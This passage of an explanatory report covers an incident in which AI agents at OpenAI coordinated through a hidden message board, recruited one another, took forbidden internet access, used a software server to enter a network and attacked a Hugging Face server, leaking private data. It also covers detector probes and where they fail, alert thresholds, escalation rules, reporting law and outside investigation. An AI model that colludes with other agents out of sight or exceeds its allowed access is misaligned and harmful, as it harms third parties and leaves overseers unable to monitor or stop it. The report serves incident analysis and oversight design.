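The probe may be detecting that a disclosure is coming, whether or not it breaks a rule. It also raised alarms when the agent had permission to share the secret, particularly if the agent had just read the file containing it. A much simpler classifier that only counted words did nearly as well after training on the same examples (0.96 on the new Qwen3-32B episodes, against 0.98 for the probe). Most of the advantage over the commercial monitor thus came from having labelled examples, so companies that can't see inside the models they use could still get most of the benefit.

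The probe transferred well to scenarios it had not seen, but all six scenarios used the same template, with one recruiter, one target and a secret that was an exact string of characters. A threshold for halting agents transferred badly even within this setting. Raghav set it so that about one in twenty refusing episodes in the training data would trigger an alarm, but 29% of the new refusing episodes triggered one. Nobody has yet tried the method on recruits that go on to recruit others, which is how the board grew.

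### Warnings that reached the wrong people

OpenAI staff noticed agents using a message board in both May and June, so better detectors would not have solved the company's main problem in the weeks before the attack. The team that saw this in May also saw agents getting forbidden internet access. The responders in June worked out that agents were also using the software server as a route into the network, and still let the evaluation continue.

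When the server failed in July, staff treated the break-in as an ordinary intrusion. They fixed the flaws they knew about and reported a vulnerability to the server software's maker. But none of the earlier warnings about the message board had reached the leaders in charge, and by then the agents were sharing information better than the company was.

OpenAI attributes part of the problem to behaviour that did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A message board that has harmed nobody does not look like a security emergency, and a break-in during a hacking test can look like an expected result. The company is therefore writing rules that list unauthorised coordination between agents as sufficient reason to escalate and specify who can pause a run.

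Under the new monitoring system, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, they then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. An hour might just have been enough on 11 July, when about 80 minutes passed between the first leak of private data from a Hugging Face server and the steep rise in the number of agents attacking. However, the hour starts only once the system has detected a problem. The rule can also halt research over false alarms, and if this keeps happening, staff will be tempted to raise the threshold for alerts.

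### Disclosure and outside investigation

Outsiders usually depend on the developer to tell them what happened. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion into its systems when OpenAI disclosed its own part in the incident on 21 July, a day after discovering the connection. Many other incidents have no victim to announce them. Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, these incidents involved unreleased models and included communication between separate environments.

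The law requires some reporting, but mostly after serious harm. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its legal requirements. The California act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under either law, developers would probably not have to report agents that had only found one another and begun to recruit, although a warning at that stage would be most useful to other developers.

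OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and gives guidelines for investigating misalignment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments. Without such assessments, a developer's documentation is less convincing, since the developer also decides which incidents to investigate.

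The METR and Redwood investigation is the best example so far of what outside investigators can do. In six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found much that the company's own report omits, including much of how agents recruited one another. But OpenAI supplied the material, and the transcripts covered only a small fraction of the agents it had launched. The investigators also had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, read much of the material.

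More time would help, and so would using another company's model as a second analyst, if the developer were willing to show it confidential transcripts. Having two analysts would also let investigators estimate how many cases both had missed. Suppose one model finds ten agents that considered alerting a human and another finds eight, with four agents on both lists. The second model found four of the first one's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40% of cases. There are then probably about 20 cases in total, including about six that neither model found. This estimate assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both overlook the same kind of case, or both tend to excuse other AI systems, the true number will be higher.
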